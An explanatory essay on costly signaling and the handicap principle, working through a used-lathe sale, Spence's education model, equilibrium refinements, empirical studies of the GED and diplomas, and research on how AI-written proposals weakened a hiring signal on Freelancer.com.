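# Costly signaling, the handicap principle and credible messages

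## When a claim can be believed

A costly signal is an act that makes a claim believable because those for whom the claim is false would not find the act worthwhile. Economists use the idea to explain diplomas, warranties and advertising, and biologists use it to explain antlers and long tails. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) traces the theory to two works of the 1970s, one on education as a signal in the job market and one on animal display.

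The sale of a used lathe shows the problem that such acts solve. The owner has run the lathe for years and knows whether it is sound, but a buyer who looks it over for twenty minutes does not. The owner of a faulty lathe would also say that it is sound, since saying so costs nothing and a sound lathe sells for more. The buyer therefore learns nothing from the owner's claim.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used cars to show what this does to a whole market. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences to the economics prize Akerlof shared that year, reduces his argument to two qualities, and the same reasoning applies to lathes. Suppose that half the lathes on offer are sound. A sound one is worth $10,000 to a buyer, and a faulty one is worth $4,000 for its parts. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most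 the average, $7,000. An owner who values a sound lathe at $8,000 will not sell at that price. Once buyers realize that only faulty lathes remain on offer, the price falls to $4,000. The sound lathes go unsold, although any price between $8,000 and $10,000 would have benefited both buyer and owner. Akerlof counts this lost business among the costs of dishonesty, in addition to the losses of cheated buyers.

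In signaling theory, the owner is the sender, who knows something and makes a claim, and the buyer is the receiver, who must decide whether to act on it. The sender's type is the hidden fact that the receiver wants to know, here the condition of the lathe. The owner's bare assurance is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and cannot be checked.

In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes equilibrium through the receiver's beliefs. An employer guesses what each signal means and sets wages accordingly, applicants respond to those wages, and the employer keeps the guess if the people hired turn out as expected. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the signal reveals the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal and the receiver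 learns nothing from it. The lathe market is in a pooling equilibrium when every owner says "sound" and no buyer pays attention.

### Two inequalities

Now suppose both owners have to sell because they are closing their workshops. Each gets $10,000 if the buyer believes them and $4,000 if not, so being believed is worth $6,000 to either owner.

For a signal to make the claim credible, belief must be worth more than the signal costs to the sender whose claim is true, and less than it costs to the sender whose claim is false. With B for the gain from belief and C for the cost of the signal:

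B(true) > C(true)

B(false) < C(false)

If the first inequality fails, owners of sound lathes do not send the signal, and if the second fails, owners of faulty lathes copy it.

Suppose an owner offers to run the lathe under full load in front of the buyer. Each day costs the owner of a sound lathe $100 in power and wages, but it costs the owner of a faulty one $1,000 because a mechanic has to stand by and replace whatever breaks. For a trial of *d* days, the first inequality requires 100*d* < 6,000 and the second requires 1,000*d* > 6,000, so any trial longer than six days and shorter than sixty separates the two kinds of owner. At seven days, the owner of a sound lathe pays $700 and keeps $9,300. The owner of a faulty one would have to spend $7,000 to gain $6,000, and so does not offer the trial. Buyers are therefore correct to expect that only sound lathes will complete a week's trial.

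A two-day trial does much worse. The owner of the faulty lathe pays $2,000, ten times what the honest owner pays, and still comes out ahead. Both lathes pass, buyers discover that passing means nothing, and the price of a tested lathe settles at the average of $7,000. Yet both owners may go on running trials, because buyers assume the worst of an owner who refuses and offer $4,000. This is a pooling equilibrium in which everybody pays for a signal that carries no information. (With trials of between three and six days, some owners of faulty lathes may bluff while others give up, which is a hybrid equilibrium.)

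MacKie-Mason's lecture notes *Hidden Characteristics III* (2008) give a similar example. An employer values fast learners at 18 and slow learners at 9, and a third of the applicants are fast. Any given amount of schooling costs slow learners 1.5 times as much as fast learners. Even so, if the employer requires less than 2 units of schooling, both groups meet the requirement and everyone earns the average, 12. A difference in cost is therefore not enough. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that costs must differ "sufficiently". When both types gain equally from being believed, by the inequalities this means that the gain must lie between the two costs.

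The gain from being believed can easily be larger for the liar. If the owner of the sound lathe is free to keep it, as in Akerlof's market, the choice is between selling at $10,000 and keeping something worth $8,000, so being believed is worth only $2,000. It is still worth $6,000 to the owner of the faulty lathe. The trial must still last more than six days, but the honest owner will now accept it only if it lasts fewer than twenty.

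A week's trial does not improve the lathe, and it leaves the honest owner $700 poorer than if the buyer could have seen the lathe's condition. Changing the numbers would not eliminate this loss. Sobel shows that in the standard model of signaling, every type except the lowest does worse in a separating equilibrium than it would if the receiver knew the truth.

### Why an equal price for all fails

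Suppose a trade association sells a gold seal to any owner who pays the fee, without inspecting the lathe. Belief is again worth $6,000 to both owners. The first inequality requires a fee below $6,000 and the second requires a fee above $6,000, so no fee lets buyers use the seal to tell the owners apart. If the fee is below $6,000 and buyers trust the seal, both owners buy it, and buyers soon have no reason to trust it. If the fee is above $6,000, neither owner buys it.

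Under the heading "A Critical Assumption", Spence argues that unless signaling costs fall as ability rises, all applicants facing the same wages will invest in the signal in the same way, and the employer cannot use it to tell them apart. His argument also assumes that a higher wage is worth the same to every applicant. If being believed is worth more to honest signalers than to dishonest ones, a signal can be credible even when it costs both the same.

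### Four ways to satisfy the condition

The table gives four signals that meet both inequalities for the lathe. All amounts are in dollars, and both owners have to sell.

| Signal | Gain from belief if sound | Cost if sound | Gain from belief if faulty | Cost if faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day trial | 6,000 | 700 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Flat fee, with later orders at stake | 9,000 | 7,500 | 6,000 | 7,500 |
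| Deposit of 9,000, lost if the lathe breaks down | 6,000 | 450 | 6,000 | 8,100 |
| Test cut that a worn lathe cannot make | 6,000 | 50 | 6,000 | No sum is enough |

A costly signal can be believed when the same act has different costs for different types. Economists usually assume that each additional unit of the signal costs a better type less than a worse one, which they call the single-crossing condition. The signal may have no practical use. In a fable that MacKie-Mason retells, a king wants a wise wife for his idle son, and every princess claims to be wise. He sets them fifty problems in constrained optimization. Only one princess takes the test, since the others would first have to go to college, and the kingdom is not worth that effort to them. The test identifies a wise princess even though nobody needs constrained optimization to run the kingdom.

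In the second row the costs are equal and the benefits differ. Suppose an owner who is believed sells to a factory, which runs the lathe and, if it runs well, places further orders worth $3,000 in profit. An owner who is not believed sells to a scrap dealer, who never switches it on. Being believed is now worth $9,000 to the honest owner and $6,000 to the dishonest one, so a flat fee of $7,500 separates them. The fee works like the gold seal, because only a seller who expects future orders would pay it. The arrangement depends on the factory finding out the truth and having more business to give, so it does not help an honest seller who is leaving the trade.

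The trial and the fee are both sunk costs, which the owner pays when sending the signal, whether or not the claim is true. A contingent cost falls due only if the claim proves false or the promise is broken. The owner in the third row leaves $9,000 with a notary and loses it if the lathe breaks down within a year. If a sound lathe breaks down one time in twenty, the deposit costs its owner $450 on average. If a faulty one breaks down nine times in ten, it costs $8,100. The deposit costs the honest owner less than the trial would, and would cost nothing if sound lathes never broke down. Other examples are guarantees from used-car dealers, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions as a response to Akerlof's problem, and the framed degree on a doctor's wall. Sobel observes that patients can reasonably assume the degree is not a forgery, because a doctor who misstates her credentials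 faces large penalties.

Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, makes the same distinction in biology. The burden of a peacock's tail comes from growing and carrying it. Male sparrows have plumage patches that indicate how well they fight, and other birds harass, attack or exclude a sparrow whose patch is misleading. Marsili adds that such penalties deter deception only if they outweigh the gain from it and somebody detects it. In the deposit example, if the buyer can prove a breakdown to the notary only half the time, the dishonest owner's expected loss drops from $8,100 to $4,050, and lying becomes profitable again. Careful wording can have a similar effect. Marsili describes how speakers phrase things so that they can later deny having meant them, and an owner who says that the lathe "has never given me any trouble" has promised less than the buyer may think.

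A good reputation makes claims more credible when people return to the same market, since they lose future business if a claim proves false. Spence studied senders without one. Job seekers, he writes, are in the market too seldom to invest in a reputation for accurate signaling, so the cost of the signal has to make their claims credible instead.

The last row is the extreme case of different costs. The owner cuts a steel bar to within a hundredth of a millimeter while the buyer watches. A lathe with a worn spindle cannot do this, so the dishonest owner cannot send the signal. A signal is an index if a sender without the quality is physically unable to produce it. Sobel treats an index as an ordinary signal whose cost to the wrong sender is so high that the receiver can rule that sender out. His example is a pianist, who can prove by playing that she has at least a certain level of skill,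 but cannot prove that she has no more, since she may be holding back. The test costs the honest owner almost nothing, but it proves only what it tests, and a clean cut does not show the condition of the gearbox.

### When talk is enough

In cheap talk, both costs are zero. The two inequalities then hold only if a sender gains from being believed when the claim is true and loses from being believed when it is false. Some senders would lose if a false claim were believed, but the seller of a faulty lathe would gain.

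In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a company that wants to place Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding one 0, because it would bore her. If it is low, the demanding job is worth 0, because of the stress, and the undemanding one 1. Claiming high ability therefore gains her 2 if the claim is true and loses her 1 if it is false. She has no reason to lie, so the company can believe her.

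Farrell and Rabin then change one number. The demanding job is now better paid and harder to monitor, so it is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability. A false claim to high ability now gains her 1 instead of losing her 1. Both types want the same response from the company and will say whatever produces it, so her words no longer carry information. Even a flat charge of 1.5 for making the claim would restore credibility, because being believed is worth 2 to an able Sally and only 1 to a less able one.

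Common interests make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it. If the company ignores whatever Sally says, she may as well say anything, and if her words are unrelated to the truth, the company is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this "babbling" equilibrium absurd between people who share a language, but software agents that learn by trial and error start without one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a minimal case in which one agent sees which of two equally likely states holds and another must choose the matching action. Both earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Guessing earns each of them 0.5 on average, and a two-symbol code raises that to 1. Agents that learn to ignore the communication channel have also reached an equilibrium, however, and a wider channel would not move them out of it.

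Free messages can also be informative in real markets if the senders want different things. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 percent lower than other items but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will take less money for a faster sale. Patient sellers could use round numbers too, but they would rather wait longer than receive lower offers.

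All of this assumes that senders lie whenever they benefit from it. Farrell and Rabin suspect that people lie less than that, and point to a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk freely realized more of the gains from trade than theory allows for self-interested bargainers with private information. The two inequalities already allow for a dislike of lying, since it is a cost that falls only on a sender whose claim is false. A buyer would have to know the lathe's owner well to have some idea how large that cost is.

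## Spence's model of education as a signal

An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be. The job may take months to learn, and the contract may fix the wage in the meantime, so Spence compares hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket. The employer can see schooling, work history, age, sex and perhaps a criminal record. Spence's 1973 model explains how schooling can come to predict productivity even if it teaches nothing useful for the job.

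The model runs in a loop. Employers offer each level of schooling a wage equal to the productivity they expect from workers who have it. Workers choose the level that leaves them best off after its cost, which includes fees, time and the strain of studying. Employers eventually learn what the people they hired can do. If the results don't match their beliefs, they revise the wages and the loop starts again. Workers need not intend to signal anything, since someone who goes to college only because graduates earn more still gives employers information.

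Spence borrows the distinction between signals and indices from the political scientist Robert Jervis. Signals are visible characteristics that applicants can change, such as schooling, and indices are those they cannot, such as sex. Age is also an index because applicants cannot control how it changes. Whether a characteristic counts as a signal or an index depends partly on prices. People could buy a house to impress a lender, but the cost would far exceed the benefit, so Spence counts home ownership as an index in the loan market. Biologists use "index" differently, for a signal that an individual lacking the advertised quality cannot produce. An applicant's age is an index only in Spence's sense and may be unrelated to ability.

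### The schooling example

In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2, and schooling doesn't change what either group produces. An amount *y* of schooling costs a less able worker *y* and an able worker *y*/2. Employers believe that workers with at least *y\** units of schooling are able and that all others are less able, so they pay the first group 2 and the second group 1.

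Schooling short of *y\** costs something and earns nothing, and so does any schooling beyond it. Every worker therefore chooses either none or exactly *y\**. For employers to be right, the less able must prefer none and the able must prefer *y\**:

Less able: 1 > 2 − *y\**, so *y\** > 1

Able: 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** < 2

Any education threshold *y\** between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. At 1.5, the required education would cost a less able worker 1.5 and raise the wage by 1. An able worker gets the same raise at a cost of 0.75, which leaves 1.25 of the wage of 2. These are the two inequalities from the sale of the lathe, with a gain of 1 for both types and costs of *y\** for the less able and *y\**/2 for the able.

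Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, gives the general formula. If the groups produce *f*₁ and *f*₂ and pay *c*₁ and *c*₂ per unit of schooling, the threshold must satisfy

(*f*₂ − *f*₁)/*c*₁ < *y\** < (*f*₂ − *f*₁)/*c*₂

The range of schooling levels that can separate the two groups is wide when schooling costs the able much less than the less able, and it disappears when the cost is the same for both. Schools must also offer an amount within that range. If they offered only courses of one unit or three, one unit would not deter the less able, and three would cost the able 1.5 for a raise of 1.

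### The single-crossing condition

When schooling can take any value, workers' choices depend on the raise that would just compensate them for a little more of it. In the example, a less able worker needs a raise of 1 for each additional unit and an able worker needs 0.5. An offer of 0.8 for another unit therefore persuades only able workers to get more schooling.

On a graph with schooling on the horizontal axis and the wage on the vertical axis, an indifference curve joins the combinations that a worker likes equally well. The curves slope upward, more steeply for less able workers, so a curve for one type can cross a curve for the other only once. This gives the single-crossing condition its name. If the slopes were equal, any offer that attracted the able would attract the less able too. In Sobel's formulation, if a lower type is indifferent between two combinations of signal and response,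 a higher type strictly prefers the one with the higher signal. Alan Grafen's model of animal display uses a similar assumption.

Schooling may fail to separate able workers from less able ones even when its total cost is lower for the able. Suppose able workers find the first years of schooling easy but the later ones a burden, because they are giving up better work to stay in school. Let *y* units cost them *y*²/2, while the same amount still costs the less able *y*. The total cost is lower for the able for any amount below two units, but after the first unit each addition costs them more than it costs the less able. With a wage gap of 1, thresholds between 1 and 1.41 still separate the two groups. With a wage gap of 3, no threshold does, because it takes more than 3 units to deter the less able and the able give up at 2.45.

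With more than two types, Sobel constructs the cheapest separating equilibrium from the bottom up. The lowest type chooses the signal it would choose if everyone knew its type, and each higher type then chooses the cheapest signal that the type just below will not copy. Spence's example can be extended with a third group, whose members produce 3 and for whom *y* units of schooling cost *y*/3. The bottom group takes no schooling and earns 1. The middle group takes 1 unit and nets 1.5. The top group must take 3 units to keep the middle group from copying it, because a middle-group member who took 3 units would net 3 − 3/2 = 1.5, no more than by taking 1. Two units would be enough to deter the bottom group, so the third is needed only to deter the middle group.

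*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) treats a continuous range of types starting at zero. In a separating equilibrium, the worst type sends no signal, and a differential equation determines how the signal rises from there. For example, if a worker who produces θ pays 1/θ per unit of schooling and chooses *A*(θ) units, then passing for someone slightly more productive raises the wage at a rate of 1 and the cost at a rate of *A*′(θ)/θ. These rates must be equal in equilibrium, or the worker would choose a different amount of schooling. So *A*′(θ) = θ, and because *A*(0) = 0, *A*(θ) = θ²/2. The schooling costs θ/2, so every worker spends half of their wage on signaling.

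### Who pays for the information

In the two-group example, the lowest education threshold that separates the groups is 1, or slightly more if less able workers who are indifferent would choose to meet it. An able worker then earns 2 and nets 1.5 after the 0.5 cost of education. If nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone the average product, which is 2 − *q*, where *q* is the share of less able workers.

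| Share of less able workers | Wage for everyone without signaling | Less able, with signaling | Able, net of schooling | Average loss per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.495 |

Signaling always leaves less able workers worse off, because employers can now tell them apart from able ones. Able workers gain only if the less able are a majority. If *q* is below one half, 2 − *q* is more than 1.5 and signaling leaves both groups worse off. Schooling adds nothing to output, so the last column is what able workers spend on schooling, averaged over all workers.

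An able worker who skips school looks like a less able one and earns 1, so no worker can escape this arrangement alone. Spence remarks that nobody is acting irrationally, although a coalition of workers might profit from upsetting it. A higher threshold leaves able workers worse off, with a net of only 1.05 at 1.9, and employers learn no more than they did at 1.

Both groups lose from signaling when *q*, the share of less able workers, is below one half. The threshold is one half because schooling costs the able half as much as it costs the less able. Spence shows more generally that the able can benefit from signaling if *q* exceeds the ratio of their cost per unit of schooling to that of the less able. If schooling cost the able a tenth as much, they could gain even when the less able made up 15 percent of applicants.

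### Why there are many equilibria

Every threshold between 1 and 2 gives a separating equilibrium, and there are also pooling equilibria. In one, employers think that people without schooling are a random mix and pay them 2 − *q*, but would pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling. If *y\** is more than 2*q*, schooling is not worthwhile even for the able, so nobody goes to school and employers never find out whether their belief about people with schooling is right.

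In another equilibrium, everyone gets the same amount of education, so it doesn't distinguish more able workers from less able ones. Employers pay 1 to anyone below the threshold and 2 − *q* to anyone who reaches it, where *q* is the share of less able workers. If half of the workers are less able and the threshold is 0.4, both groups get 0.4 units of education, because going without would lower their wage from 1.5 to 1. Spence concludes that a job can have a stable entry requirement that conveys no information. This equilibrium can exist even if schooling costs the same for both groups.

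The model has multiple equilibria because of what employers believe about education levels that nobody chooses. Employers can correct mistaken beliefs about the graduates they hire, but not about applicants who never appear. As *How Wasteful is Signaling?* points out, the easiest way to sustain an equilibrium is to have the receiver, here the employer, assume that any unexpected signal comes from the worst type. Workers who fear this assumption keep to the expected choices, so it is never tested.

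Spence uses this to show how two identical groups can fare differently. In his example, men and women have the same mix of abilities and the same schooling costs. If employers judge each sex by its own record, women's choices do not affect what employers believe about men, and each sex can settle at its own schooling threshold. If the threshold is 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, able men net 1.45 after schooling costs and able women net 1.05. Alternatively, only able men may get schooling while all women skip it and earn 2 − *q*, in which case less able women earn more than less able men. An outsider who saw able women earning less than educated men might think their lack of schooling had made them less productive, but schooling does not affect productivity in the model.

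### Selecting the cheapest equilibrium

Economists call the separating equilibrium with the least schooling the Riley outcome, after John Riley. In the example, the less able take no schooling and the more able take 1 unit. Riley argued in 1975 that only this equilibrium could survive experiments by employers, according to Perri's *Reconsidering Spence* (2014).

If the threshold is 1.6, for instance, an employer can offer 1.95 to anyone with 1.2 units. The able would net 1.35, up from 1.2. The less able would net 0.75, less than the 1 they net now, so they would not apply. The employer gets able workers for slightly less than they produce, and others can do the same with lower thresholds until the threshold reaches 1. According to Perri, Spence mentioned this kind of competition but saw little incentive for it.

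Riley also argued that even the separating equilibrium with the least schooling might not hold. This can happen when less able workers are rare. If they make up a tenth of applicants, an employer can ignore schooling and offer everyone 1.7. Able workers prefer that to 1.5, less able workers prefer it to 1, and the employer gains because the average worker produces 1.9.

*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) restricts what a receiver may believe about an unexpected message. Without such a restriction, many equilibria survive, some of them unintuitive. Under the paper's intuitive criterion, the receiver must rule out any type of sender that could not gain from the message however favorably the receiver responded, provided that some other type could gain.

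Take again the equilibrium with a threshold of 1.6, and let a worker turn up with 1.2 units. The employer can reason as follows:

1. A less able worker nets 1 by staying out of school. The best possible response to 1.2 units is a wage of 2, which would leave that worker 0.8. No less able worker would do this.
2. An able worker nets 1.2 by going along with the threshold. A wage of 2 for 1.2 units would leave 1.4, so an able worker might do it.
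3. The worker must therefore be able, and the employer should pay 2.

Once able workers expect this response, they stop at 1.2 units and the equilibrium breaks down. The same reasoning rules out every threshold above 1, but not a threshold of 1 itself. If the employer paid 2 to a worker with 0.9 units, a less able worker would gain by getting 0.9 units, for a net payoff of 1.1. The employer may therefore still suspect that a worker with 0.9 units is less able, and the separating equilibrium with the least education survives.

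Pooling fails the criterion too. Suppose the share of less able workers, *q*, is one half. If nobody goes to school, everyone earns 1.5. A worker who gets 0.8 units of schooling could net at most 1.2 if less able and 1.6 if able. Only an able worker could gain from this, so the employer must conclude that the worker is able. Any amount of schooling between *q* and 2*q* upsets the equilibrium in the same way.

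With three or more types, the criterion can fail to rule out excessive schooling. In the earlier example, where the three groups produce 1, 2 and 3, the middle group might take 1.5 units, more than it needs, and the top group 3.5 to stay distinct from it. If an applicant then appears with 1.2 units, the employer cannot rule out the bottom group, because even that group would take 1.2 units for the highest possible wage, 3. Sobel describes a stronger restriction called D1, under which the receiver attributes the unexpected signal to the type that would gain from it under the widest range of responses. The middle group would gain from any wage above 1.85, while the bottom group would need more than 2.2 and the top group more than 2.23. The employer therefore concludes that the applicant belongs to the middle group and pays 2. The middle group is then better off with 1.2 units than with 1.5,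 so the original equilibrium fails. Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, give conditions under which a closely related restriction leaves a single outcome. Sobel reports that in the standard model D1 leaves only the separating equilibrium with the least schooling.

### When the less able are rare

The selected outcome does not depend on how many less able workers there are, which Sobel calls an unreasonable property. If one worker in a hundred is less able, the able still take a full unit of schooling and net 1.5, although they would earn 1.99 if nobody went to school. If there are no less able workers, the able need no schooling and earn 2, a gain of 0.5 each.

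*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) discusses this problem as the "Stiglitz critique", using a two-type version of Spence's model. When one worker in a hundred is less able and no one gets schooling, the intuitive criterion rejects the pooling equilibrium. A less able worker who got 0.015 units of schooling, for example, would net at most 1.985, less than the 1.99 available without schooling, while an able worker would net 1.9925. The employer therefore infers that an applicant with 0.015 units is able, and the able worker's gain of 0.0025 is enough to rule out an equilibrium that was better for everyone.

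The weak point is the employer's assumption that a less able worker can still earn 1.99 without schooling. If able workers start getting 0.015 units of schooling, only the less able will remain without any, and employers will pay them 1. The less able would then want 0.015 units too, so the unexpected schooling would no longer show that a worker is able.

George Mailath and two colleagues proposed an alternative called undefeated equilibrium in 1993. As Perri explains, less able workers realize that the pooling wage will disappear if the able deviate. Pooling then survives whenever the able do better under it than in the Riley outcome, which in Spence's example means whenever the less able are a minority. This removes the jump, but Sobel notes that refinements which select pooling here, unlike the intuitive criterion, do not rest on dominance arguments and may rule out every equilibrium in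 other games. Signaling looks more wasteful under the intuitive criterion, which predicts schooling precisely where the two groups would most like to do without it, than under undefeated equilibrium, which predicts none there.

### Sorting people into jobs

Output stays the same in the basic example because every worker does the same job. Perri quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was asked whether education is wasteful in the model and answered that "it permits the sorting", which may itself benefit society. Spence had also raised this point and worked out a version with two jobs, in which signaling could raise or lower welfare.

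Perri (2011), in *Spence Revisited*, calculates when each outcome occurs. Suppose able workers produce 3 in a skilled job and less able workers produce 1, and everyone produces 2 in an unskilled job. As before, schooling costs less able workers *y* and able workers *y*/2, so the lowest schooling threshold that separates the two groups is 1. The able then net 2.5 in skilled jobs, and the less able earn 2 in unskilled ones. Without signaling, employers put everyone in whichever job yields more on average.

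- If fewer than half of the workers are able, everyone would otherwise do unskilled work for 2. Signaling raises the able to 2.5 and costs the less able nothing.
- Between one half and two thirds, everyone would otherwise do skilled work. Signaling moves the less able to work they do better, and the extra output exceeds the cost of schooling.
- Between two thirds and three quarters, the able still prefer to signal, but schooling costs more than the better sorting is worth.
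- Above three quarters, the able would earn more than 2.5 without signaling, and in an undefeated equilibrium nobody signals.

Perri concludes that wasteful signaling does not appear to be the most likely outcome when the gains from sorting are substantial. This conclusion depends on the undefeated equilibrium refinement. Under the intuitive criterion, able workers would still signal above three quarters, and schooling would be wasteful from two thirds up.

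Schooling costs may also differ for reasons largely unrelated to ability, such as family income. In his 1981 chapter, Spence analyzes a version of the model in which schooling raises productivity and its cost is only loosely related to ability. If cost and ability are perfectly correlated, everyone gets too much schooling. If they are not, high-ability people who face high costs may get far too little, and employers pay them as if they were average for their level of schooling.

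The same chapter compares pure signaling with two other explanations of why educated people earn more. In a human capital model, schooling raises anyone's output from *f*₁ to *f*₂, and people with low schooling costs get it. In a rationing model, output depends only on the job, and schooling determines who gets the good jobs. All three models produce the same visible pattern, in which some people have *y\** units of schooling and earn *f*₂ while the rest have none and earn *f*₁. Schooling is efficient in the human capital model, but in the other two it redistributes income without adding to output. To tell the models apart, a researcher would need to know what less able people would produce with the schooling, or what able people would produce without it, but neither case occurs in equilibrium.

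## What diplomas and job applications reveal in practice

Workers with more schooling earn more, as one would expect whether school teaches useful skills or only sorts people by ability.

The learning explanation even gets the size of the pay gap about right. Autor, in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, a lecture note for students at MIT, sets out a model by the economist Jacob Mincer in which everyone has the same ability and can borrow at an interest rate *r*. Someone who starts work now earns *w*(0) every year. Someone who first spends a year in school earns *w*(1) every year, starting a year later. If careers never end, which simplifies the sums and changes little, the two streams of income are worth today

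*w*(0)(1 + *r*)/*r* and *w*(1)/*r*

If an extra year of school were worth more than starting work right away, everyone would take it, and if it were worth less, nobody would. The two choices must therefore be worth the same, so *w*(1)/*w*(0) = 1 + *r*, where *w*(0) and *w*(1) are the salaries without and with the extra year and *r* is the interest rate. At 7 percent interest, a year of school has to raise a $30,000 salary to $32,100. Autor reports that over the past century an extra year of schooling in the United States has raised pay by about 5 to 10 percent, close to the interest rate.

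Spence's model makes most of the same predictions, including that people go to school before they start work, because an early signal raises their pay for longer. The model allows pay to rise in line with the interest rate but doesn't require it. Asking employers would not settle the matter because, as Autor points out, the equilibrium is the same whether or not they believe that school makes people more productive. An employer who learned that school teaches nothing would still pay graduates more, as long as graduates produced more.

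### On either side of a pass mark

One way around the problem is to compare people with the same skills but different certificates. If employers see the certificate but not the test score behind it, a difference in their pay should come from the certificate.

The GED is an exam that gives American high school dropouts a certificate meant to be equivalent to a diploma. States used to set different pass marks, so the same score earned the certificate in some states but not in others. In *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000) compared the later earnings of dropouts with such scores. Because pay also differs between states for other reasons, they subtracted the difference in earnings between the same states among dropouts who scored high enough to pass anywhere. Suppose, hypothetically, that low scorers earn $10,000 in states where they pass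 and $8,500 in states where they fail, while high scorers earn $11,000 and $10,700 in those states. Then $300 of the $1,500 gap is due to the states, and the other $1,200 is due to the certificate. They found that the certificate raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10 to 19 percent but had no statistically significant effect for dropouts from minority groups.

*The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) compares students who barely passed an exam required for an ordinary diploma with students who barely failed it. A point or two either way is largely luck, so the two groups should be equally skilled, and both had spent the same number of years in school. Some students who fail get a diploma later, so the difference in earnings has to be divided by the difference in the share of students with a diploma. For example, if passing raised that share by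 50 percentage points and average earnings by 1 percent, a diploma would raise earnings by 2 percent. Clark and Martorell found little evidence that a diploma raised earnings at all.

The two results may both be right. A certificate's effect on pay depends on how much more employers expect from people who have it than from otherwise similar people who don't. Employers have little evidence for judging a dropout without a GED. A student who failed the exit exam has stayed to the end of high school and can say so in an interview, so the missing diploma may hardly lower an employer's expectations. Employers may also not check whether applicants have a diploma, which would let students who failed claim one.

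The GED estimate, which compares states, is valid only if the gap between low and high scorers would have been the same everywhere without the certificate. The diploma estimate compares students a point apart, which requires much weaker assumptions. Both certificates can also lead to college or training, and anything people learn there would make the certificate look more valuable as a signal than it is. This bias makes the near-zero diploma result more convincing and the GED result less so. But students on either side of the pass mark had the same schooling, so the diploma result doesn't show whether employers treat the years of school themselves as a signal.

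### Proposals before ChatGPT

Writing a job application doesn't make someone better at the job, so its value as a signal isn't confused with learning, as a diploma's can be. Applications also allow a test that schooling does not, because the effort of writing one suddenly fell for everyone. Language models such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, can write a polished application in seconds. Weak applicants can then submit good applications too, so employers should stop relying on the quality of an application as a signal.

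Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where people hire freelancers for one-off tasks. Applicants send a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and their 2.7 million applications. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score each proposal on nine criteria. Five measured tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job, and counted double. These five scores were set to zero if the proposal was nearly identical to another by the same worker.

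Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) improved a worker's chances of winning the job as much as lowering the bid by $26. The average bid was about $149.

Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying, but they had to spend that time again for each job. The other four criteria covered grammar, tone, and relevant skills and experience. A worker could write one text that met most of them and paste it into every application, and Galdin and Silbert could not detect that employers paid extra for it. A small effort was thus enough to make a proposal informative if workers had to repeat it for each job.

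Tailored proposals seem to have worked by showing effort. The same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when they spent more time on it, and among workers who got the job, those who had spent longer on the proposal were more likely to finish with a five-star rating. A proposal's tailoring score also predicted ratings, but the link was about 41 percent weaker once Galdin and Silbert accounted for the time spent.

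### After the cost fell

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click, using the job post and the worker's profile. Employers cannot see who has used it. Galdin and Silbert score proposals on a scale that runs to 18. Proposals written with the tool average 11.9, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. In applications from late March 2024 onward, employers valued a score one standard deviation higher only as much as a $15 lower bid.

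The score also stopped predicting five-star ratings, although the time a worker had spent on the application still predicted them. Knowing how much effort a worker had made was as useful as before, but employers could no longer infer it from the text. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

Proposal scores varied more than before, whereas in a textbook pooling equilibrium the proposals would all have become alike. But employers could no longer learn much about the applicants from the differences in scores.

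### Simulating a market without the signal

A comparison of the market before and after ChatGPT cannot isolate the loss of the signal. Employers may have started giving some jobs to AI, for example, or workers may have changed which jobs they applied for, as the Tuck School of Business explains in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the signal from it:

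1. Workers differ in ability and in what it costs them to do the job. Each chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. The model assumes that effort costs able workers less, which is Spence's single-crossing condition.
2. The data show how bids and effort affected a worker's chance of getting the job, and so what another minute of effort was worth. A worker who spent four minutes where others stopped after one must have found effort cheap, so the model counts that worker as able.
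3. These estimates show how much a good proposal revealed about ability. Combined with actual hiring decisions, they imply that employers would pay about $52 for one standard deviation more ability.
4. Writing then becomes free. Employers ignore proposals and choose by price, reputation, country and time of application, and workers adjust their bids.

In the resulting equilibrium, employers hire the top fifth of workers by ability 19 percent less often and the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Reputation and other visible characteristics account for only about 3 percent of the variation in ability, so they are a poor substitute for proposals. Able workers also tend to have somewhat higher costs, so it is hard for them to compete on price. The chance of being hired falls by 24 percent for workers who are among both the most able and the most expensive.

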